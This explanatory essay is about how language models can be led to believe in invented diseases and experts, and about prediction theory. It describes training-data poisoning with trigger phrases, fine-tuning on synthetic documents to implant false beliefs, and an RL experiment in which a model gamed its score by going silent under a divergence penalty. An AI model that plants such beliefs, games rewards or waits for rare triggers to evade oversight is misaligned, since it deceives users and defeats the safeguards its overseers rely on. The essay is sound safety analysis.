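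Anyone who read the preprints could see that they were a joke. Translation software renders the name of the main author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser". The methods section states that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Yet The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026) reports that major chatbots were describing the disease as real within weeks. In April 2024, Microsoft Copilot called it a rare disease and Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000. A peer-reviewed article later cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave chatbots a more respectable source.

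When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms of bixonimania to the chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. In much the same way, an improbable deceiver becomes the best explanation of a paper once explanations that involve no deception have been ruled out.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how text from the web gets into training data. But a few weeks is very quick for that, and chatbots can also search the web, so some of them may have found her preprints that way. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a BBC reporter who ranked himself first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Leading chatbots repeated his claim within 24 hours. They almost certainly got it from a web search, not from training data as Schneier's title suggests.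 The reporter is real, but his list also included a few invented colleagues.

Other people invent experts for money. A former employee of a business that runs a sex shop told Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, that staff had sent publishers quotes from several fictional experts. The owners wanted a higher position in Google's results. In *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) checked the experts quoted in 250 articles from five British news brands with a history of this problem, and found more who were probably fake. A model may learn from text that quotes such invented experts, though these cases don't show chatbots repeating the inventions.

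### Ten reports or ten copies

Osmanovic Thunström spread her disease over several sources to make it look credible. Several reports do make a claim more credible if they are independent. Suppose that each independent report favours the existence of some expert by four to one, which is two bits of evidence. Ten such reports provide 20 bits, but ten copies of one report still provide only two:

ten independent reports: 4^10 ≈ 1,000,000 to 1

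ten copies of one report: 4 × 1^9 = 4 to 1

If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the expert, the independent reports bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour, while the copies bring them only to 250 to 1 against.

A website that reprints whatever it receives would carry the story whether or not the expert exists, so each copy leaves the odds unchanged. A reprint counts for a little more if editors do some checking. If each editor independently passes 90% of true stories and 60% of false ones, every reprint multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the original plus nine reprints favour the expert's existence by about 150 to 1, still far short of a million to 1.

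A learner that ignores where reports come from can't make this correction. Ordinary training treats each document as one more text to predict, so ten copies push the model in the same direction ten times. Copies are common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 news articles. Removing near-identical text helps, but the paper's detector missed every copy that a language model had reworded.

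They also asked four models whether false claims about invented people were true, with and without reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
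| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. But both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so they were not just counting copies. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims.

Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but overreacted to it. Three copies from one source are worth as much as one report, and one report had persuaded it 64% of the time. It came closer to treating the two cases alike when it could also answer "unsure". It gave that answer for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them after three copies with the note. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

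Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting details about fictional people, buildings and events. The models generally preferred information from government agencies and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

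Models do take some account of copying. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models give exact repetitions much less weight than the effect of a single message would predict. People double-count evidence too. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites human studies of this under the names "correlation neglect" and "illusion of consensus".

### How many documents does it take?

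In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on more text makes large models safer from poisoning. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the total. In a related test, where the trigger switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

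Souly and colleagues measured a triggered behaviour, not a belief. So few documents were enough probably because the clean text never used the trigger, and so never taught the model to respond to it differently. Physics textbooks in the data would contradict a false claim about gravity. An invented expert is more like the trigger, because no genuine document mentions the name. A small number of documents might therefore be enough to establish the expert's biography, though the experiment didn't test this.

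### Which false facts took hold

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) trained models on falsehoods to find out what the models could come to believe. They had a language model write about 40,000 documents, including news stories and textbook passages, set in a world where some false claim is true. They then fine-tuned another model on the documents. They counted a model as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in a wide range of situations. By this definition, the models came to believe all but the most implausible claims.

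Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. To see whether a fact carried over to related questions, they set tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last.

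They then challenged the beliefs by telling the model that its recent training contained something false and asking it to reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Letting a model reason for longer made almost no difference.

Finally, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and sort statements into true and false. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted facts in a smaller model, made these mistakes less often.

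| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold, and the stricter probe could not tell it from the truth |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Took hold, and the stricter probe missed three out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges, but the stricter probe detected it |
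| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and the stricter probe detected it |

Stating the false fact in a model's prompt also affected its answers to related questions, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged.

The order of the table fits Bayes' rule, since a less probable claim needs more evidence. The probability the model assigned to a false fact before training accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success on most of the tests. Variety in the documents also mattered, especially for related questions.

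The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference. This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' results, but their models had to choose between two disagreeing sources in a prompt, while here every document agreed. Berglund and colleagues likewise gave GPT-3 cases where two news sources disagreed when they got it to favour the more reliable one.

Training on false facts may also affect a model's other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model's probabilities for unrelated true and false statements became less extreme. Training on mathematics shifted them as well, so falsehood may not be the only cause.

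None of the examples here is an invented person, but the results suggest that a model would easily come to believe in one. New experts appear all the time, so a model may well not have come across a particular one before, just as it has no record of events after its data ends. Berglund and colleagues found some support for this when their models learned to act on descriptions of chatbots that didn't exist.

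### Believing in an expert, or in people who claim there is one

A chatbot that lists the symptoms of bixonimania may represent the disease as real, or it may represent only the fact that people have written about it. Either way, it will predict that articles about bixonimania list the symptoms. Its predictions will differ on questions about the disease itself, such as whether hospital records describe patients who had it before anyone published the name. The records should include such patients if the disease is real but not if somebody made it up, though a few doctors may have started to diagnose it since.

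The same test works for a person. Suppose planted documents describe a brilliant mathematician at a well-known university. A model that represents her as real will predict that she is on the university's payroll, while one that represents the documents as claims will predict more articles praising her but no payroll entry.

Some of Slocum and colleagues' tasks are tests of this kind, because the right oven setting depends on how cakes bake, not on what people write about them. A model that had learned only that many documents recommend 450°F should still have set the oven to 350°F. For the plausible facts, then, the models had learned more than just what people claim.

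The case of gravity is less clear. One of Wang and colleagues' models used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, yet identified the law as false when made to choose between the two versions. When it solved the problem, it may have been continuing the kind of document in which the law holds. Slocum and colleagues found a hint of this, since one of their probes relied partly on internal features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. They add that a probe may also pick up quirks of the artificial documents, so a successful probe doesn't prove that a model disbelieves a fact.

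Believing 40,000 varied documents that all agree would be quite reasonable if 40,000 people had written them independently. The models missed the possibility that a single source had produced them all. This is the same mistake as counting copies of one document as separate evidence, on a larger scale. To avoid it, a model has to represent the source as well as the claim, for example by treating each text as a record that someone said something, as Bengio and colleagues propose.

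Representing the source can also improve prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one honest medical paper in a million thanks the crew of the Starship Enterprise, and one hoax in 100 does. The acknowledgement is then about 13 bits of evidence for a hoax. A model that used this evidence would predict the rest of the preprint better than one that treated the disease as real, because it would assign a higher probability to further jokes.

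To make the predictor in the archive example trust the new paper, someone could plant forty earlier papers under the same author's name. Even if all forty were sound, they would mainly be evidence that whoever planted them was patient enough to do so.

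## How far can a learned model be trusted beyond its training data?

An author who always writes sound papers would have produced the forty planted ones, and so would an author who writes forty sound papers and then a false one. Both explanations fit the record perfectly and differ only in their predictions for the next paper.

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman used the invented word "grue" to show how general this problem is. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* defines an emerald as grue if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not been observed yet. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and is therefore also grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. The past observations are equally probable under both hypotheses, so only the prior can favour green.

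A simplicity prior seems to favour green over grue, because a program for grue needs extra bits to specify when the colour changes. But a great many other hypotheses also fit the past data and predict that the pattern will change later.

### A million possible exceptions

Suppose a predictor has a normal hypothesis that fits all its data, and a rival that makes the same predictions until a specific event, the trigger, and different ones afterwards. If describing the trigger and what follows takes 20 extra bits, the rival has about a millionth of the normal hypothesis's weight.

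However, 20 bits are enough to describe about a million different rivals. Together they weigh as much as the normal hypothesis:

2^20 × 2^-20 = 1,048,576 × (1 / 1,048,576) = 1

If none of the triggers has occurred yet, the predictor assigns a 50% probability to a departure at one of them. This is the maximum, because the weights of all possible additions to a program sum to at most one.

Any particular trigger is still very unlikely to bring a departure, because each rival has only about one part in two million of the total weight. When a rival's trigger occurs, the predictor assigns a probability of more than 99.9999% to things going on as before. If they do, it drops that rival. Once half the triggers have passed with no departure, the probability of a departure at one of the remaining triggers has fallen from a half to a third.

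Rathmanner and Hutter describe the same effect in a sequence of only ones so far. After n ones, the ideal predictor gives a zero as the next digit a probability of roughly 2^-K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. A zero therefore gets a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a shorter program can output 1,000,000. Both probabilities are negligible, and the sum of the probabilities for all n is finite.

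The danger is greatest in situations that are both new and easy to describe. A trigger that took only five extra bits to describe would give its rival hypothesis 1/32 of the normal hypothesis's weight. A new situation may also set off many triggers at once. For example, the paper from outside the archive could be the first from after 2015, the first by its author and the first to prove more than anyone in the archive could. If it set off 1,000 of the million triggers, the predictor would assign a probability of about one in 2,000 to some departure from the normal hypothesis.

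A dishonest double of an honest expert is one such hypothesis. The simulators in the malign prior argument could have the same effect without using any bits to describe a trigger.

### What Solomonoff's bound guarantees

Despite all these rivals, the ideal predictor makes only a limited amount of error in total. Suppose that the data are binary digits and that the shortest program for the process that really generates them is K bits long. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability that the next digit is a one and the true probability, and square it. Solomonoff proved that, apart from a constant,

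total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, however long the sequence continues. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of errors of that size is below 1,400. Rathmanner and Hutter add up the squared errors for both possible digits, 0 and 1, which doubles the limit.

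The proof uses the fact that the predictor averages over hypotheses that include the true process, which has a weight of 2^-K. The average must therefore be at least 2^-K times the probability that the true process gives, so the predictor's total surprise is at most K bits more than that of the true process. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this step in a form that holds for every possible sequence, not just typical ones. A standard inequality then limits the expected squared error at each step to half the expected extra surprise, measured in nats (one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, nats).

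The bound does not specify when the errors will happen. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a process may be simple for a long time and then suddenly become complex. They also give a bound on future errors, which depends on the number of bits needed to describe the true process to someone who already has the data. If the data are endless copies of one complicated picture that takes a million bits to describe, the predictor has almost nothing left to learn after the first copy. If the future will be very different from the past, the bound on future errors is nearly as large as it was at the start. Nobody can tell from the data alone which case applies.

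The word "expected" is a bigger limitation for questions about a hypothetical expert, because it means the bound weights each error by how likely the true process is to lead to it. If a condition has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever arising, a completely wrong prediction of the digit that would follow adds at most a billionth to the total, and if the condition never arises, the error adds nothing.

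A paper by an expert who doesn't exist is one such condition. When a user types its opening pages into a prompt, the predictor has to continue a course of events that the true process would almost never produce. Even if the bound holds exactly, the predictor could be wrong about everything such an expert would write.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* gives an example in Python, where a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines and one that prints ten zeros followed by ones takes several more. But someone could design a language whose basic command prints a zero the first ten times and a one after that. In this language, the second sequence would have the shorter program. Goodman made the same point about colours, arguing that "green" is simpler than "grue" only for people who start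 with "green" as a basic word.

Defenders of the theory reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator added, so changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant (Hutter, 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*). Ideal predictors based on different languages therefore converge on the same predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that there is no agreement on what makes a language natural. They suggest putting everything already known, perhaps all of science, in front of the data, so that the sequence is never short.

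This is a good reply for ordinary forecasting, but it doesn't help much with exceptions. If the translator takes 300 bits, a change of language could easily reverse a 20-bit advantage for the normal hypothesis. The data can't correct this until the trigger occurs, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then. Predictors that converge can also still disagree about rare conditions. Two predictors whose probabilities for any event differ by no more than one in a million could still disagree completely about what would follow an event that each gives a one-in-a-million chance.

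The other standard objection is that nobody can compute the ideal prior. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. In Sterkenburg's version of the argument, an opponent runs the predictor, finds a next digit to which it gives a probability of no more than 50%, and makes that the next digit of the sequence. The opponent repeats this forever. A computer can generate the resulting sequence, because it can run the predictor, but the predictor never gives more than 50% to the digit that comes next. Sterkenburg compares this with a basic lesson of machine learning, that every learning method relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others.

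Rathmanner and Hutter defend the ideal as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. They compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching through more games than there are atoms in the universe. Programs that search a tiny fraction of those games still play very well, and one beat the world champion in 1997.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that the two defences don't work together. Convergence makes the choice of language harmless only for the ideal predictor, so for its computable approximations the choice may matter permanently. The comparison with chess also has an important limit, because people can play against a chess program to find out whether it approximates perfect play well enough, but they have no such test for a prediction about an expert who doesn't exist.

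### Orbits without gravity

A neural network's prior over hypotheses is set implicitly by its design and training, so researchers have to measure it. One way is to give a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and see what it predicts for the rest.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

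Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. According to this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find out whether the model had learned something like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly.

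The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include the distance between the bodies. The program found Newton's law every time when it was run on a control model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

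The researchers found something similar in models trained on the moves of Othello, a board game. When they fine-tuned a model to report where the pieces were, it often gave a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves but had lost some of the rest.

A model trained to predict text could have serious trouble inferring who wrote it, because an honest mathematician and a patient deceiver may write the same words for hundreds of pages. If the difference between them rarely affects the next word, training does little to make the model represent it.

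Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to work out the distances that the force depends on.

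Liu and colleagues instead gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions each model received. The table shows how much of the variation in two kinds of quantity a linear readout could recover from the model's internal state.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
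|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

The model with two positions had apparently learned something like Newton's law, while the model with 100 had apparently learned something like Kepler's ellipses. The model with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who chose between them by their accuracy on familiar orbits would have chosen that one.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the model based on forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. It seems plausible for some changes. If a rocket pushed a planet onto a new orbit, two positions from after the push would be enough to predict its path, while a model that fits ellipses would still be using points from the old orbit. Neither model is likely to cope with a heavier sun, because every sun in the data had the same mass. The researchers also knew in advance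 that Newton's law needs only two recent positions, whereas nobody has comparable information about how mathematicians far beyond today's would work.

The difference between the two kinds of model also matters for inferring unseen causes. Le Verrier could infer Neptune because his law of force applied to any planet, seen or unseen. If he had just fitted an ellipse to the path of Uranus, he would have learned only that the fit was poor.

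### What an adaptable agent must have learned

The orbit model only had to do one task under one set of conditions. Doing well under many conditions is much better evidence of a world model, and two theorems make this precise.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision after someone has changed its surroundings, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The paper proves that if the agent chooses well after every change of a certain kind, it must have learned a causal model of its surroundings.

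An example with invented numbers shows how the proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. An agent guesses whether a patient will recover, and scores a point if it is right. It is told that the patient will receive a treatment with probability p, and that otherwise something will make recovery impossible. If a fraction r of treated patients recover, the chance of recovery is p × r, so a perfect agent guesses "recovery" only when this is above 50%. If the agent switches its guess to "recovery" when p reaches 62.5%, then r must be 80%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Enough questions of this kind reveal every causal relationship that affects the score, including those between things the agent can't observe.

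The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must know what has changed, and it must choose well after changes to any relevant variable and after random mixtures of those changes. Its decisions must not affect its surroundings, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this condition. If the agent makes small mistakes, the model recovered from its choices is slightly wrong and may leave out weak causal links.

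The changes must act on variables already in the model, such as by setting a variable to a fixed value. Richens and Everitt note that adding new variables and changing how the data are selected don't naturally fit this description. An expert of a kind that has never existed is more like a new variable than a new value of an existing one.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that pursue many goals in the same surroundings. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. The agent may fail more often than the best possible agent, by up to a fraction δ. The proof offers the agent pairs of alternative goals and uses its choices to work out which it considers more achievable. This gives an estimate of the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error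 of at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

Suppose an agent can handle goals of 101 steps with a δ of 10%. If an action succeeds half the time, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the truth. If the action has a 0.1% chance of some rare result, the error can be as large as about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true figure. The agent could therefore have no information about the rare result and still be this good at reaching its goals. An agent whose goals extend only to the next step needn't have learned any of these probabilities.

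In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that always failed at some goals. But their theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, and that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with transition probabilities that never change. They say it is unclear what an agent that could not see everything would have to learn about latent variables, which include an unseen author.

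Both theorems assume that a system has an ability and derive a model from it. Using them to support a prediction about a hypothetical expert would first require showing that the predictor does well on questions about such experts, which is what is in doubt. The theorems are more useful for testing claims about a system's abilities. If a system's choices imply an absurd causal model, the system can't be good at adapting to changes in the things that the model gets wrong.

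### Searching for the exceptions

A predictor might have an excellent world model and still put a millionth of its weight on an exception. This hardly matters to someone reading a single prediction, but it matters much more when a system searches the predictor's possible outputs for the highest-scoring ones.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) analyse this case when developers use the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty measures how much evidence the new system's actions give, on average, that they came from it rather than from the original. The hope is that if the original model imitates people who would never do something terrible, keeping the penalty small enough will prevent the new system from doing it.

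Cohen and colleagues prove that this can fail when the original is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Any hypothesis about how the people behave has a rival in which they behave the same way until some unprecedented event, then do whatever earns the highest score. Until that event happens, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so the data can't change the odds between them. If the rival takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator must give it about a millionth of the normal hypothesis's weight.

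A system trained for a high score can wait for the event and then act entirely as the rival predicts. This incurs a total penalty of at most 20 bits over the rest of the system's run, even if the people would never have behaved that way. In general, the number of bits depends on how simple it is to describe the score and the event. It also includes a small constant and a harder-to-estimate term that depends on the target score and the probability the imitator gave to the history so far.

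More training data helps very slowly. As simple events occur, the simplest one that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest one in your second month of life. The recent one is probably more complicated, but not by much considering how much has happened in between.

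They also looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral, now well behind the best. The model played a teacher talking with a student, and its score depended on how positive another program rated the student's replies. The researchers limited the penalty for the whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum score. Most of the penalty came from the first few silences, because once a conversation had fallen silent, the original model gave further silence a high probability. With the lower limit, this behaviour should be no more than about 22,000 times as likely as under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother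 you". In comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the trained version's about 85% of the time with the lower limit and 89% with the higher one.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is simple for reasons that have nothing to do with the score. But the experiment does show that training can make a model behave in a simple and unusual way while incurring a small penalty, mostly at the start.

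Trying to get a better answer than any author in the archive could give may carry the same risk, even without further training. Drawing a million continuations of the paper and keeping the one that scores highest can bring out behaviour to which the predictor gives a one-in-a-million probability. This is fairly safe if a proof checker does the scoring. If the score depends on how convincing a reader finds the paper, the search favours the most convincing possible author, honest or not. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when its leading hypotheses make different predictions.

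## Can a predictor model deceivers without passing on their deceptions?

A system that asks for help needs someone who can answer. Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, instead changes the question the user asks. In the archive example, the user would show the predictor a finished argument and ask how likely it is to be valid, rather than ask how an expert would continue the paper. The predictor could then explain a text as the work of a deceiver without having to write what the deceiver would write next.

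The finished argument could come from an untrusted source. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare this to proof systems in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful prover. They would even bar users from asking what an expert would do, such as how a skilled chemist would make LSD, mainly to prevent misuse.

### Claims and facts

Bengio and colleagues give the fullest account of the design. Before training, software rewrites every source. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems become statements of fact. Everything else becomes a record of which source said it and when. For example, a Flat Earth Society page claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would state only that the page said so in 2025, which is true.

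The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable. Whenever the predictor has to explain why someone wrote x, a second component, the Explainer, must list "x is true" among the possible causes. It can add others, such as that the writer was mistaken or wanted to persuade somebody. The predictor gives each cause a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to account better for the records. If people flooded the internet with posts claiming that the Earth is flat, Fornasiere and colleagues would expect an ordinary language model to start repeating the claim, and this predictor to learn mainly about the people who write such posts.

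Users can then ask whether a lemma holds, instead of whether a mathematician would say that it holds. But the predictor may not treat these as different questions, because most of its data consists of claims. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts give simpler explanations of these claims. If a compound has some property, that single fact can explain what many people write about it in different places and languages.

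However, "experts accept x" explains much of the same text as "x is true". The two differ only where experts are wrong, and few records show the truth in those cases. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he could not completely rule out that the meanings of such variables would drift. He suggested checking them against an ordinary language model, but this would not help much where that model repeats the experts' mistake.

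Sorting the sources into claims and statements of fact is also a problem. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the software but don't provide a finished method. The predictor weighs a false claim against other explanations, but it takes a statement of fact as certain, so if a forged instrument reading is labeled as fact, no amount of other evidence can count against it. The boundary between the two categories is also unclear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas Bengio and colleagues would record published scientific theories as claims.

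### Training without feedback from the world

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the rewritten data and a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so training only moves the predictor towards it. The training loss is zero only if every answer matches the posterior.

Training must also ignore whatever happens when people use the answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A predictor that earned a better score when its published forecasts came true could learn to do something similar.

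Developers would therefore fix the dataset before training starts. They could add later events to a future model's data, but they could not use them to score the current model or choose between its versions. This rule is stricter than the setup for the counterfactual oracle, which is scored on real outcomes whenever nobody reads its answer.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a symmetry. Swapping future events that the prior treats as equally likely must not affect training. Their example is a number that moves left or right at random, with odds that depend on published forecasts. A predictor with the symmetry can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point, because any pull towards 10 on one side of zero comes with an equal pull towards −10 on the other. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

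### When the system withholds an answer

Before the system releases an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the chance of a harm the designers have specified, with and without releasing the answer. If releasing it raises that chance by more than a set amount, the system outputs "no prediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the figure.

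The system can also decline to answer because it is uncertain. Bengio describes a version that replies "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that with enough data and computing power, its confident answers will be right, although it may reply "unknown" about things it could have worked out. For uncertain events, a user can ask whether the ideal posterior probability lies between, say, 90% and 95%, a question that has a definite answer.

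This guarantee covers the questions people typically ask. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions, and a question about a proof beyond anything in the archive is likely to be rare. Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors has the same weakness.

Small risks can also compound. If each of 1,000 answers raises the odds of harm by 1%, and the effects multiply, together they multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume that the combined risk stays acceptable, because testing each answer separately doesn't ensure this.

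### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system never answered anything. Training starts from a random network and could pass through dangerous predictors on its way to the posterior. They prove that at every step of training

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

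Both terms are defined over bands of possible predictors with roughly equal training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band when networks are random, before training. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that fraction in any band. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is instead a trillion, the bound is 100%, which is useless.

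The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times R_shell, so the average over all bands can't exceed that product. The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that both terms are small, and neither can be computed in practice.

On R_shell, they argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale.

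But one flaw could cause all of the errors, so the number of errors is a poor measure of how rare a dangerous predictor is. If one predictor in a million had a general blind spot for slow psychological harm, the dangerous fraction would be at least about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate could collapse if harmful errors line up with changes to the network that barely affect its loss. The dishonest double of an honest expert is an example of a single flaw causing many errors, since a short rule can produce any number of coordinated departures from the expert's answers.

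The argument about C_bad is that no training signal points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. This is plausible but hard to test. Researchers could search a narrow band of loss for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The most relevant bands are also the hardest to sample, because random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's.

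Another result, which doesn't depend on C_bad or R_shell, is that with enough training the predictor approaches the posterior, and the whole system becomes as safe as it would be with the posterior itself. This doesn't establish whether the posterior is safe.

### A deceiver inside the posterior

The posterior might explain its data by positing a hidden strategic actor. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one, because its answers depend only on the prior and the data and serve no goal. They add that if such an explanation came to dominate, people could find it by asking the predictor to explain the data. The posterior would also predict harm from the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

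To test this reply with invented numbers, suppose the paper from outside the archive comes with a computer program that engineers will use if the predictor's answer is that it works. The chance of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds its answer or if the author is honest. The system withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm.

| Probability that a deceiver wrote the paper | Predicted chance of harm if one did | Overall predicted chance of harm | Result |
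|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.1% | Withheld |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.15% | Released |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Released |

In the first row, the reply works. The predictor takes the deceiver seriously and expects harm, so the system stays silent.

The second row describes a patient deceiver, who has so far done nothing an honest author wouldn't do. No evidence has raised the probability of deception, so querying the predictor will return the same small probability for this author as for any other. The predictor's reasoning is correct, but if the author is a deceiver, there is an even chance of harm. Bengio and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover harm from honest errors caused by a lack of data.

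In the third row, the predictor assigns a probability near 1 to a deceiver being at work and still predicts no extra harm. This could happen if the designers' description of harm doesn't cover what the deceiver plans to do. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose that description, which they call an important and very difficult question. Asking the predictor who wrote the paper would help here, because the answer would be "probably a deceiver".

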